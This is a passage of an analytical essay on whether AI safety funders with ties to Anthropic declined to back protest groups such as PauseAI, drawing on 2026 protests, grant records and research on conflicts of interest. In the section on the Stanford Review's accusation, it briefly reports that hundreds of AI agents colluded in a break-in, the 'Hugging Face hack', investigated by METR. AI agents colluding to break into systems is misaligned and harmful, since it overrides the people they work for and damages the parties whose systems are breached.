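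The chants were mild. Africanews' *US* (2026) recorded the chant "ASI is not a race, build it at a human pace" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) and signs that spelled out RSI as "Really stupid idea".

Stop AI took over at noon. Its members sat down in front of the entrance doors, and police arrested four of them at the request of the building's owner and later issued citations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Guido Reichstadter, addressing the crowd by megaphone, called himself a co-founder of the group. Stop AI had said it removed both founders in 2025, so either it had taken him back or he was speaking for himself.

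A third protest, in New York, had little to do with AI safety funders. About 30 people gathered outside the Nasdaq exchange in Times Square to object to the power of "tech oligarchs" and the danger to workers' pensions if AI shares collapsed. Several were arrested too, organisers told Common Dreams (*'Stop the Tech Oligarchs'*).

The San Francisco rally suggests that Anthropic's friends have not silenced the whole field. Coxon had worked at Anthropic until September. Other former allies have also publicly turned against the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it remained committed to building AI that puts safety and humans first.

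This evidence is weaker against the milder view. Coxon and Kokotajlo had already left their jobs, so they had given up much of what might have kept them quiet. A better test would be how many people in the crowd still hoped for a job at Anthropic or a grant from its friends. The rally is also weak evidence about donors, because its organisers planned it only a couple of days ahead and few funders can have had the chance to refuse support.

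### Whether the protesters were too polite

Karthik Tadepalli was encouraged by the turnout at the Ban RSI rally but uneasy about its messaging, as he explained two days later in *The pro-Anthropic protest* (2026). Some signs were what he expected, such as "regulate AI now", but others were insider jokes, like "What did METR see?", or reproaches aimed at Anthropic, such as "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". He thought these signs presented Anthropic as an ally that had misbehaved. One speaker ended by shouting "shut it down!" to cheers, then took the microphone again to explain that this meant shutting down recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli feared that reporters would see a quarrel among insiders and conclude that the matter wasn't urgent.

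He found the explanation in an article by Michel Justen, who had interviewed an organiser named Hu. "It's conflicting because we actually like these people," Hu said of Anthropic's staff. Hu respected them and thought many had good characters, but added that well-meaning people had done great damage before through naivety or motivated reasoning.

This is the best direct evidence for the milder view, because Hu described the friendship as a difficulty for the protesters. But it comes from a protester, not a grantmaker. If friendship can soften protesters' message, it could plausibly make a grantmaker with the same friends less willing to fund the rally, though that is only an inference.

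Courtesy may also have been a tactic. Anthropic's employees can argue with their managers, refuse work or resign as Coxon did, and they may stop listening to protesters who insult them. Raemon's post reads like an attempt to persuade them. He credited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with real convictions and acknowledged how hard the staff worked on safety. He then told them they were badly overconfident. Unless they had a very strong reason to keep doing their jobs, he said, they should spend their time arguing with the leadership or urging politicians to pass laws that would stop the company.

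Outsiders may have had some influence on Anthropic's staff. Tadepalli quotes a New York Times essay in which Jasmine Sun reported that some employees had begun asking whether the company should stop training better models even if its competitors carried on. Amodei rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists, which suggests that some were listening, but Sun's report does not show that politeness was the reason. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, doubted that demonstrations would move staff who had "really drunk the Kool-Aid".

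Tadepalli anticipated the tactical argument and answered it from his own experience. In 2022 he helped organise a strike by graduate students at the University of California. Many students liked their supervisors and worried that striking would damage the relationship. The organisers did not soften their message, but they explained that the dispute was collective, not personal. The professors he talked to understood, and he expected sympathetic people at Anthropic to understand too.

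The comparison only partly supports his case. The students wanted better treatment from the university, and their supervisors could sympathise without giving up their own work. Anthropic's researchers have more reason to take offence, because Ban RSI wants them to abandon a line of research that many of them consider essential, and a ban might also cut the value of their shares.

Earlier marches were less friendly, so friendliness was a choice rather than a habit of the whole movement. When about 400 people marched on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July 2026, the organiser, Michaël Trazzi, led them in chanting expletives at Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported that marchers in September called on OpenAI and Anthropic employees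 to quit.

The difference might come from the organisers' friendships, their judgement about what works, or both. If Ban RSI protested at a company where its organisers know fewer people and they were just as courteous there, the tactical explanation would become more likely.

### The hunger strike

Four days after the rallies, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted the company to stop recursive self-improvement, spend all its money on lobbying for an AI treaty between two countries, and warn its users directly about its product. He also asked Californians to call Governor Gavin Newsom and request a legislative session on the subject. A second protester had joined him by the third day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. Callender said it would be bad press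 for Anthropic if he had to go beyond 40 days, and that he planned to protest at OpenAI next.

Reichstadter had set a discouraging precedent. He fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days in September 2025, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. Morgan (2026) reports in *Inside the AI resistance* that the fast drew press coverage but no response from the company.

*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. At the time, Callender was on the tenth day of his hunger strike, about a hundred people had come to a rally, and four had accepted arrest. Friendships with Anthropic staff could explain some of that gap, but in any movement most people will attend a rally and very few will go to jail or stop eating.

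## Which funders paid for protest and which did not

The largest known grant to a protest group came from two investors in Anthropic. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $1,017,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, which coordinates PauseAI's national chapters. Tallinn also gave $38,000 to the German chapter. These grants count against the idea that ties to AI companies made funders refuse protest groups, because if that were true, the funders with the strongest ties should have refused most often.

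Moskovitz's share is the more surprising. Open Philanthropy, which he financed, has no known grant to any protest group, under that name or as Coefficient Giving. But in 2026 he gave money through a process in which other people assess the applicants, and some of it went to a campaign that would stop Anthropic along with every other AI company.

### What happened to Moskovitz's money at SFF

Tallinn gave PauseAI Global $1,017,000 in the round, his fourth-largest grant, not counting pledges to match other people's donations. Moskovitz's grant to it was slightly above the average of his 70 grants, which total about $29 million. Together, the two donors gave PauseAI Global more than twice what it had spent since 2023.

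His other grants through SFF also differ from what his own grantmakers had chosen. The largest, just over $3 million, went to Lightcone Infrastructure. Its head, Oliver Habryka, is among Open Philanthropy's harshest critics and had lost much of his funding from it. Another $137,000 went to AI Safety Camp, the training programme whose leaders include Stop AI protesters. Open Philanthropy had turned it down.

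The same donor, with the same interest in Anthropic, funded very different groups once other people chose the grants. This fits Habryka's account, in which Open Philanthropy staff avoided grants they might have to defend to a busy donor, much better than the idea that the donor was determined to keep money from Anthropic's critics.

The timing also counts against a purely financial explanation. Anthropic shares were worth far more in 2026 than in 2023, when Holly Elmore says Open Philanthropy refused to explore a pause. If the shares had driven the decisions, Moskovitz's reluctance should have grown. But opinion had also changed, and by the summer of 2026 many AI company employees were asking for a slowdown, so a grant to PauseAI probably looked less hostile than it would have in 2023.

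### How one enthusiast can be enough

SFF's method partly explains why protest did better there. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how the previous year's round worked. Twelve recommenders each estimated how much good every additional dollar would do at each applicant, and revised their estimates after talking to one another. Tallinn made a similar estimate for each recommender, in effect deciding how much of his money to let that person direct. Software then combined the two sets of figures, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

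The method deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everybody finds acceptable. In the 2025 round, for example, AI Safety Camp's entire $200,000 came from one of the three panels of recommenders, a three-person panel for applications concerned with freedom. The main panel gave it nothing. A project that divides opinion like this would have a harder time at a foundation where staff must agree on a grant and then put it to a donor.

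Tallinn has more control than the word "delegation" suggests, though. He sets each recommender's weight, can change the result, and can fund groups the process passed over. If Moskovitz had the same powers in 2026, he could have removed PauseAI Global's grant but did not.

SFF did not fund any PauseAI group in its 2024 or 2025 rounds. The 2025 recommenders included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, which supports a halt, so they are unlikely to have been shielding Anthropic. PauseAI groups may have gone unfunded for ordinary reasons, either because none applied or because the recommenders thought the money would do more elsewhere.

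In the same round, Tallinn pledged up to $1.6 million to MIRI itself, most of it on condition that MIRI raise matching donations. In 2024 he had given $288,000 to the Center for AI Policy, the lobbying group that closed after Open Philanthropy declined to fund it.

### PauseAI US

Elmore's organisation, PauseAI US, has fared less well than PauseAI Global. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she put its annual budget at $440,000 and its staff at three, and said she wanted to raise $1 million for 2026. The budget was about 0.1% of what Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reportedly spent on AI safety in 2025, so cost alone can't have deterred it.

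She also named SFF and the Future of Life Institute as supporters. The institute reported in *PauseAI US* (May 2026) that it had recommended $200,000 for raising public awareness and building community engagement. That would cover nearly half of the annual budget, or a fifth of Elmore's target.

Support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is harder to trace, because PauseAI US does not appear among its grants for the 2024, 2025 or 2026 rounds. Any money probably came earlier or through another channel. It may have been a speculation grant, a fast award that SFF makes between rounds. SFF's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* describes about 20 volunteers who can each make such grants from a combined budget of roughly $10 million. Elmore gave no dates or amounts, so SFF's help may have been small.

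SFF's 2026 round is a problem for her theory. SFF funded PauseAI Global generously and gave PauseAI US nothing, though both campaign for a pause. A donor who wanted to protect Anthropic from pause advocacy would have had to refuse both. The difference must have another explanation, such as Elmore's reputation for harshness, a view that PauseAI Global had better plans, or PauseAI US not applying. PauseAI US may threaten Anthropic more, because it works where the company has its headquarters and where Congress would pass any binding law, but a campaign for a binding international treaty would threaten Anthropic too.

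When a reader inferred from Elmore's appeal that major funders were not excited about PauseAI US, she replied that it had many funders and was in better shape than charities that depend on Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. The reader withdrew the remark. PauseAI US had also done well in the previous year's donation election, in which users of effective altruism's main forum vote on how to divide a pot of money. It narrowly missed a payout, but some donors who had read the discussion gave separately. Elmore's complaint is therefore mainly about one funder and the people who followed its lead.

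### Six funders compared

The table lists what is publicly known about each funder. "None confirmed" means that no grant or refusal is firmly established, though there may have been one.

| Funder | Ties to AI companies | Known grants to protest groups | Known refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Main donor invested in Anthropic; co-founder married its president and later joined it | None directly; Moskovitz gave PauseAI Global $480,000 through SFF in 2026 | Declined in 2023 to explore a pause, by Elmore's account |
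| SFF | Tallinn, its main donor, led Anthropic's first funding round; Moskovitz also gave through it in 2026 | PauseAI Global, $1,497,000, and PauseAI Deutschland, $38,000, both 2026; PauseAI US, amount and date unknown | None confirmed; no PauseAI group in the 2024 or 2025 rounds |
| Future of Life Institute | Tallinn is a co-founder; no large stake in an AI company known | PauseAI US, $200,000, May 2026; also the largest single funder of PauseAI, total unknown | None confirmed |
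| Long-Term Future Fund | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Manifund donors | Vary by donor; Manifund itself received $90,000 from Tallinn in 2024 | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Longview Philanthropy | Received $1.2 million from Tallinn in 2024; likely to advise Anthropic staff on giving | None confirmed | None confirmed |

SFF made the largest known grant for protest, although its ties to AI companies would suggest that it, like Open Philanthropy, should be among the least supportive funders. The Future of Life Institute does fit the critics' prediction, since its money came mostly from a gift of cryptocurrency and it has backed protest most consistently. But it also published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it would want to fund people campaigning for one whatever it owned.

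That difficulty affects every row, because the beliefs that led some donors to invest in Anthropic also shaped their view of protest. Six funders are far too few for a statistical test to separate the effect of those beliefs from that of the investments. Only the first three rows contain a decision about a protest group that anyone can examine, and the only refusal reported there comes from Elmore's recollection of a conversation.

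Funders' refusals rarely become public, and their lists of grants may also be incomplete. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the Long-Term Future Fund had made 327 grants over the previous 16 months, and that 52 of the recipients had asked it not to publish a report on them. That period ended just before PauseAI began, but a protest group wary of attention could make the same request today.

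According to their report, the fund accepted 37.4 per cent of all applications, including those it rejected at a glance, so even an applicant who had no dispute with anyone would be refused more often than not. If a funder that wanted to protect Anthropic would refuse a protest group 90 per cent of the time, and an impartial funder would refuse it at the fund's ordinary rate of 62.6 per cent, then someone who thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of protection only from 50 to about 59 per cent after one refusal. Open Philanthropy says it turns down the vast majority of the opportunities it sees, so a refusal there should be even weaker evidence.

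The grants in the table with published amounts total about $1.7 million, all from 2026. The AI safety field as a whole expected to receive roughly $1.8 billion that year, about a thousand times as much. Protest groups may have received considerably more than is public, but the undisclosed amount would have to be very large for protest to make up more than a small share of the field's funding.

### Open Philanthropy's campaigns against food companies

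Open Philanthropy has funded confrontation with companies outside AI. Its farm animal welfare programme has for years supported The Humane League, Mercy For Animals and similar groups, which press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. These groups usually start with a private request. If the company refuses, they picket its restaurants or offices, run advertisements linking its brand to cruelty and encourage customers to complain. They stop when the company signs a pledge. Staff at Open Philanthropy have described such campaigns as among the programme's greatest successes.

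Neither a general distaste for protest nor a belief that public pressure never moves companies can therefore explain the funder's attitude to PauseAI. Critics can reasonably ask why a foundation that paid people to embarrass restaurant chains would not even study a campaign against AI companies.

A funder that ranks grants by measurable results could have good reasons, unrelated to Anthropic, to support cage-free campaigns but not PauseAI. Cage-free campaigns make a narrow demand that a company can meet and stay in business, and campaigners can count the pledges and estimate how many hens each one affects. Nobody can do this for a pause. An AI company can't meet PauseAI's demand by changing a supplier, and a pause by one company alone might do little good.

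The difference in access suggests instead that Open Philanthropy may have been protecting its relationships with AI companies. It did not need egg buyers to let its grantees test their products or advise on their safety policies, so it lost nothing by annoying them, but it stood to lose a lot by annoying AI companies. The comparison therefore makes dislike of protest a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out either honest strategy or a wish to protect access.

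A closer test would be a campaign that used the animal groups' methods on an AI company, with a demand the company could meet. The Midas Project comes close, with public campaigns over specific failings such as broken safety promises. SFF gave it $31,000 in 2024. Coefficient Giving's critics would have a much better case than they have now if it were willing to fund such campaigns against OpenAI but refused to fund them against Anthropic.

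### Irreplaceable and Pull the Plug

Two newer groups have backers who are harder to identify. One is Irreplaceable, an American group launched on 28 August 2026 that wants AI paused and placed under public control. According to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, it was hiring organisers at $2,000 a week to coordinate student walkouts at more than 100 colleges that October, with each organiser covering about a dozen campuses. That would take at least nine organisers, costing $18,000 a week. Three months of their pay would exceed half of PauseAI US's annual budget, so someone with substantial money evidently supports the group.

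Irreplaceable does not disclose who funds it. Protos, citing The Atlantic, reported that one of the campaign's strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for the Center for AI Safety. It also reported that the founder of an AI safety fellowship had described Irreplaceable as originating from the center. Protos covers cryptocurrency and is openly hostile to effective altruism, so its suggestion that the campaign is a front for the movement needs more support than one shared employee and a line in an announcement. But if the center did create Irreplaceable, an established AI safety organisation would itself have moved into street protest.

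That would matter for the accusation against donors, because Tallinn is a major supporter of the center. Between late 2023 and 2026, SFF granted the center and its political arm nearly $8 million of his money, including pledges that depend on matching donations. None of those grants names Irreplaceable, and most predate it. But general support can pay for anything a charity does, so money from an early Anthropic investor may have indirectly helped launch a campaign to pause AI, though nobody has shown that it did.

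Organisers of Pull the Plug, the British group, told The Guardian that an anonymous funder who works in AI was backing it, according to a copy of the article on Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine website. The article added that tech insiders fund several campaigns against rapid AI development, without naming any. A Croatian summary, srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, also credits The Guardian but says only that the donor works in the technology industry. The donor's employer is unknown, and may be a company that none of these groups has picketed.

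Pull The Plug's *About Us* says the group raises money from members, foundations and individuals, but names no donor. It also says the group is not against AI. The group's main demand is for the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and make binding decisions about how AI develops. An employee of an AI company could support this demand without wanting the company to close.

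Pull the Plug's tactics are more confrontational than its demand. Its members have interrupted an AI conference and a dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking, and about 300 people had joined by autumn 2026. One of its founders, Frieda Lurken, also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* PauseAI helped Pull the Plug organise a march in London in February 2026. However, PauseAI Global's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the Guardian that direct action such as these interruptions was "extremely counterproductive". A funder worried about backlash could therefore cite Fournes as a reason to support PauseAI but not Pull the Plug.

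The anonymous donor paid for protest despite having a job in AI. The donor may have asked for anonymity out of fear of consequences at work, and if so, career interests may have kept other employees from giving at all. This is only a hint, because donors ask for anonymity for many other reasons, including modesty and a dislike of fundraising calls.

### The accusation that the same network organised a slowdown

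In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published nearly the opposite accusation to Elmore's. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, argued that effective altruists had used a network of foundations, non-profits and political committees to build public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Wang claimed that they had planned the effort in advance and exploited events such as the Hugging Face hack and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

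Wang's main example is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 in which 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. Wang traces both to effective altruism through their leaders' earlier jobs, their political donations and their funders.

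Wang is right that SFF funded Encode, with $50,000 in 2024 and $516,000 in 2025. But both grants were for general support, and SFF made them before the Hugging Face hack, so they can't have been a response to it. They do link Encode to Tallinn's money, but that link is very weak evidence of who thought of the letter.

Other links are weaker than they look. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, was a director at Longview in 2024 and 2025, and Wang notes that Longview had received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund, but FTX collapsed in 2022, before Hedley took that job. Wang also says that two members of Congress who introduced AI bills after the hack, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, had accepted donations from Anthropic. American companies may not give directly to candidates for Congress, so that money must have come from employees or a political committee. Either could indicate goodwill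 towards Anthropic, but the company does not decide what individual employees give.

He also writes that more than 1,200 AI agents colluded in the break-in. METR, which investigated it, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. The error doesn't affect his argument about donors, but it is a reason to check his other details.

Steven Adler, who also leads Guidelight, is hard to place in a pro-Anthropic network. Wang points out that he gave money to a political committee financed largely by a group that Anthropic supports, but Adler is also one of Anthropic's harsher public critics. He may like the committee's candidates and dislike the company. Wang writes that Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute before Guidelight. The institute promotes technological progress, so it seems unlikely that he learned to campaign against it there.

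Wang and Elmore both start from real connections among donors, charities and companies and infer a plan from them. Elmore concludes that the network suppressed calls for a pause to protect Anthropic, while Wang concludes that it manufactured calls for a slowdown to gain influence. Both could be partly right if the donors favoured calls for a slowdown that the companies' own employees would sign but disliked protests outside the companies' offices. SFF's $1.5 million for PauseAI Global is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because PauseAI organises street protests and wants far more than the letter's signatories asked for.

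That grant is better evidence for Wang's case than most of the links he lists, because it shows two of the field's largest donors financing a campaign to stop AI development. But SFF published the amounts and the donors' names, which is evidence against a secret campaign.

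## What research shows about conflicted judgement and donor control of movements

Medicine had a version of this argument long before AI safety did. Doctors complained that rules about conflicts of interest punished honest people for the misdeeds of a few. Dennis Thompson of Harvard made the case for such rules in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which judgement about a primary interest, such as patients' welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as money. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes this wording, and a committee of the National Academies later drew on Thompson's article for its own definition.

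Thompson (2009) explained in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that a conflict of interest is a risk that people know from experience with similar cases. Giving in to the conflicting interest is a separate offence, such as negligence or bribery. Elmore's charge that Open Philanthropy lied to her alleges an offence of this second kind.

Thompson argued for rules that ignore motive because finding out how much each interest influenced a single decision would take an intrusive inquiry. Outsiders would usually fail anyway, since even the people deciding don't always know their own motives. Some doctors asked critics to judge their decisions instead of their finances. Thompson replied that most people affected by a decision can't assess it, and that experts may be able to do so only after the damage has happened.

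So he asks how likely the interest is to sway judgement and how much harm would follow if it did. Influence is more likely when the interest is larger relative to a person's usual income, when the relationship is longer and closer, and when the person has more freedom to decide. The harm is greater when the consequences spread beyond one case and when nobody independent reviews the decision. Moskovitz's conflict of interest looks severe on most of these measures, which is a good argument for safeguards but not evidence that he turned anyone down to protect Anthropic.

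Conflict-of-interest rules usually focus on money because it is easy to count, but Thompson didn't think money was more corrupting than other interests. His list of secondary interests includes professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends and family, which covers most of the non-financial ties in AI safety. He treats a clash between two proper aims, however, as an ordinary ethical dilemma rather than a conflict of interest. On that view, a grantmaker who protects their access to AI companies has a conflict of interest if they do it for status, but not if they do it for the mission.

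### What disclosure did to advice

Thompson thought disclosure was often necessary but usually not enough, partly because patients may trust a doctor more after the doctor discloses a conflict. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can also make the advice worse. The full numbers are in Cain's dissertation of the same title.

The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some of them, the estimators, guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each one for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer they came. Other students, the advisers, examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggestion for an estimator. In one group, advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more if the estimator guessed too high.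 In one of those two groups, the estimator could also read how the adviser earned money, in a note in large type under the suggestion.

The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Advisers rewarded for accuracy | Rewarded for high guesses, undisclosed | Rewarded for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisers' suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
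| Estimators' guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimators' distance from the true value | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $3 more than they privately believed, and those with a disclosed one about $7 more. Estimators may have trusted the disclosed advice a little less, but their guesses moved away from it by under $2.50 more than in the undisclosed group, which was not enough to offset the $4 rise in the suggestions. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the scepticism they expected, or may have felt it was acceptable to mislead an estimator who had been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied both mechanisms in later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

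Cain acknowledged a flaw in the coin-jar experiment. Students generally guessed too low, so inflated advice often pulled them towards the truth. With disclosure, the average guess almost exactly matched the true average, even though individual guesses were further out. He therefore ran another experiment in which 261 people valued four real houses near the campus, working in the same pairs throughout. This time the warning did make estimators discount the advice significantly. But advisers still inflated their suggestions most when they had to write out the disclosure by hand, and the effect on earnings was similar.

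Other experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms can offset the harm. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) respond that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, and that it remains risky where bias is unintentional. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. AI safety has little of that competition, since applicants compete for a few funders.

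For AI safety, these results are more useful for choosing a remedy than for judging the accusation. If Coefficient Giving went back to publishing staff relationships, as it did until 2017 under its old name, outsiders would know which decisions to examine. But the grantmakers' judgement might not become any fairer, and a few of them might feel freer to follow their preferences once they had disclosed their relationships.

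The coin advisers also seem to have distorted their advice knowingly. Their private estimates hardly differed between the groups, so most of the distortion came from reporting numbers they didn't believe. That resembles Elmore's accusation of lying more than the unconscious bias that other critics suspect.

### When people try to be fair

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people could set aside a conflict of interest when they had good reason to. They put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each side. The agents first advised their clients in public, then each wrote a private valuation for the experimenter. The experimenter asked them to be as impartial as they could and offered a bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure.

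The experts had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

The researchers had expected money to drive the bias. Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's result, and others the chance of future business from the client. The private valuations did not differ significantly between these groups. Agents on the fixed fee favoured their client even though they gained nothing by it.

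On this evidence, taking a side can be enough to bias someone who owns no shares. Among the ties between AI safety funders and AI companies, the closest match is probably Luke Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board, which gave him a duty to one party, as these agents had. A grantmaker who merely has friends at Anthropic has no such duty. A third experiment gave some agents a few minutes to get to know their client by chatting about home towns and hobbies, and again found no significant effect, but so short a chat is a poor test of how a marriage or a shared house affects judgement.

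The result about pay also does not show that large fortunes are harmless. Only a few dollars were at stake, and each version had only 56 agents, spread over three conditions and two sides, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

Moore and colleagues also gave five difficult cases to 139 professional auditors at a large accounting firm, telling half that the company in question had hired them and half that an outside investor had. Those told they worked for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those told they worked for the investor. The auditors had good reason to be careful, because the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

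If ties to Anthropic changed grant decisions by about as much as that eight-point gap, most of the refusals would have happened without them. The bias would still be worth correcting, but it would be almost impossible to see in any one case. A real tie could have a much stronger effect than an instruction on a questionnaire. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals can become compromised without realising it.

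Justin Bekelman of Johns Hopkins led a review of 37 studies on financial ties between scientists and industry, according to *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science*. Eleven found that industry-sponsored research tends to reach conclusions that favour industry. The review also covered how common such ties were, so the other 26 studies did not necessarily find the opposite.

Bekelman cautioned that there could be many reasons for the pattern. Journals publish positive results more often, and Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, pointed out that drug companies don't submit their negative ones. Published research can therefore favour its sponsors even if every scientist is honest. Similarly, the milder criticism of AI safety funders is that grants and careers accumulate around the companies without anyone planning it. Refused grant applications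 go unpublished, like the negative drug results, and much can depend on them.

### Foundations and the civil rights movement

Any claim that Anthropic shares explain donors' reluctance to back protest needs a comparison with donors who had no such shares. The best-studied case is the American civil rights movement. Its outside supporters included churches, unions, foundations and individuals, and most had no obvious financial stake in segregation.

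*Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, summarises a study by Jenkins and Eckert (1986) that compared newspaper reports of the Black movement's activities with data on its funding. The study found that Black Americans mobilised before the money came, whereas some sociologists had argued that outside money decides whether a movement rises or falls. The money went mostly to moderate organisations, especially from the mid-1960s, and declined after 1973, once disruption had subsided.

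They concluded that the funding had "channeled" organisations in a more moderate direction. Donors can have this effect without giving orders. They choose groups with offices, paid staff and acceptable tactics, those groups grow, and the movement comes to look more like them. However, some of the money went to known militants, apparently because donors supported them rather than because they wanted to tame them, and the funding did not seem to have drawn the movement away from the more militant Black Power agenda.

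Groups can also become more moderate as they professionalise. The slides summarise Staggenborg's research on abortion rights organisations, where paid activists brought formal rules and greater stability but also a shift towards conventional tactics. PauseAI US now puts most of its effort into connecting voters with their representatives, a focus it adopted without any known grant from Open Philanthropy.

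Herbert Haines studied how militants in the civil rights movement affected moderate groups' income. His 1984 article and the book that followed, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, are the main source for the idea of radical flank effects in this movement. He ranked seven organisations from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical, and tracked their outside income from 1952 to 1970. Moderate groups' income generally rose from 1957. After 1965, income fell for SNCC and for the Congress of Racial Equality, the next most radical. Haines concluded that the radicals had frightened donors into supporting the moderates.

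His data are poor, however. Morgan (1990) noted in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that 46 per cent of the outside income was estimated or missing. She also thought it unclear how he had chosen the seven organisations, which did not include the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, although their growing appeal was part of his explanation. J. Craig Jenkins wrote, in praise quoted on the publisher's page, that the book showed "beyond a doubt" that radicalism had helped on balance. The data are too weak to support that certainty, and incomes might also have risen because the public had come to sympathise with the cause.

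Haines also noted that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during what he considered an unprecedented racial crisis, and that both met long-standing demands of moderate groups. If he is right, funders who avoid AI protest for fear of backlash may have its effect backwards, and picketing could bring money and influence to the think tanks they prefer. But AI companies and their staff have been allies of many AI safety groups, and some are becoming their donors, so they could withdraw help in a way that segregationists never could.

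### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

Jenkins and Eckert described which groups donors chose, while Megan Ming Francis, in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), examined how a donor influenced a group it had already chosen. She calls this movement capture, in which private funders use their money to shape the agenda of organisations that need the money.

In 1916, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) launched a major campaign against lynching and mob violence. It organised mass demonstrations, lobbied Congress for an anti-lynching bill and won a landmark Supreme Court ruling on criminal procedure. By 1925 it was badly short of money and had no prospect of a large donor for this work. The American Fund for Public Service, usually known as the Garland Fund, then offered the biggest donation the NAACP had ever received, on condition that it work on education. After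 1930, the NAACP turned to campaigning against segregated schools.

Francis compared the two organisations' archives because each recorded the relationship differently. She also coded the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940, eleven sets a year, to see how often directors discussed racial violence compared with labour, education and voting. She argues that the fund was a principal cause of the change and that the NAACP's Black leaders had not simply changed their minds. In a post that the University of Washington publicised, she attributed the fund's influence to how much it "had to offer the cash-strapped NAACP".

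A writer in The Forge, a publication for community organisers, reads Francis's article together with Evan Faulkenbury's history of voter campaigns as showing that funders and the movement influenced each other, a gentler conclusion than Francis's own. The education campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, so a defender of the fund could say that it chose the better campaign. Francis would reply that the choice belonged to the people facing the violence, and that nobody can know what the abandoned campaign might have achieved.

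Her theory predicts that capture is most likely when an organisation is young, funders are scarce or money is running out. PauseAI US was in roughly those conditions when it asked Open Philanthropy for support. By Elmore's account it got none, so it had no grant that could have changed its agenda. PauseAI Global, which received large grants in 2026 from two investors in Anthropic, is closer to the NAACP's position. If it comes to depend on their money, it could soften its demands in the hope of another grant, without anyone asking it to.

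### Donors without a stake

The donors in these histories did not need shares in the other side to prefer respectable methods. Foundations funded lawyers and lobbyists rather than militants, and the Garland Fund steered the NAACP towards the courts, though it had nothing to gain from lynching. An AI safety funder with no tie to any company might well have treated PauseAI US the same way, which makes it harder to blame Anthropic shares for funders' general preference for research and quiet policy work.

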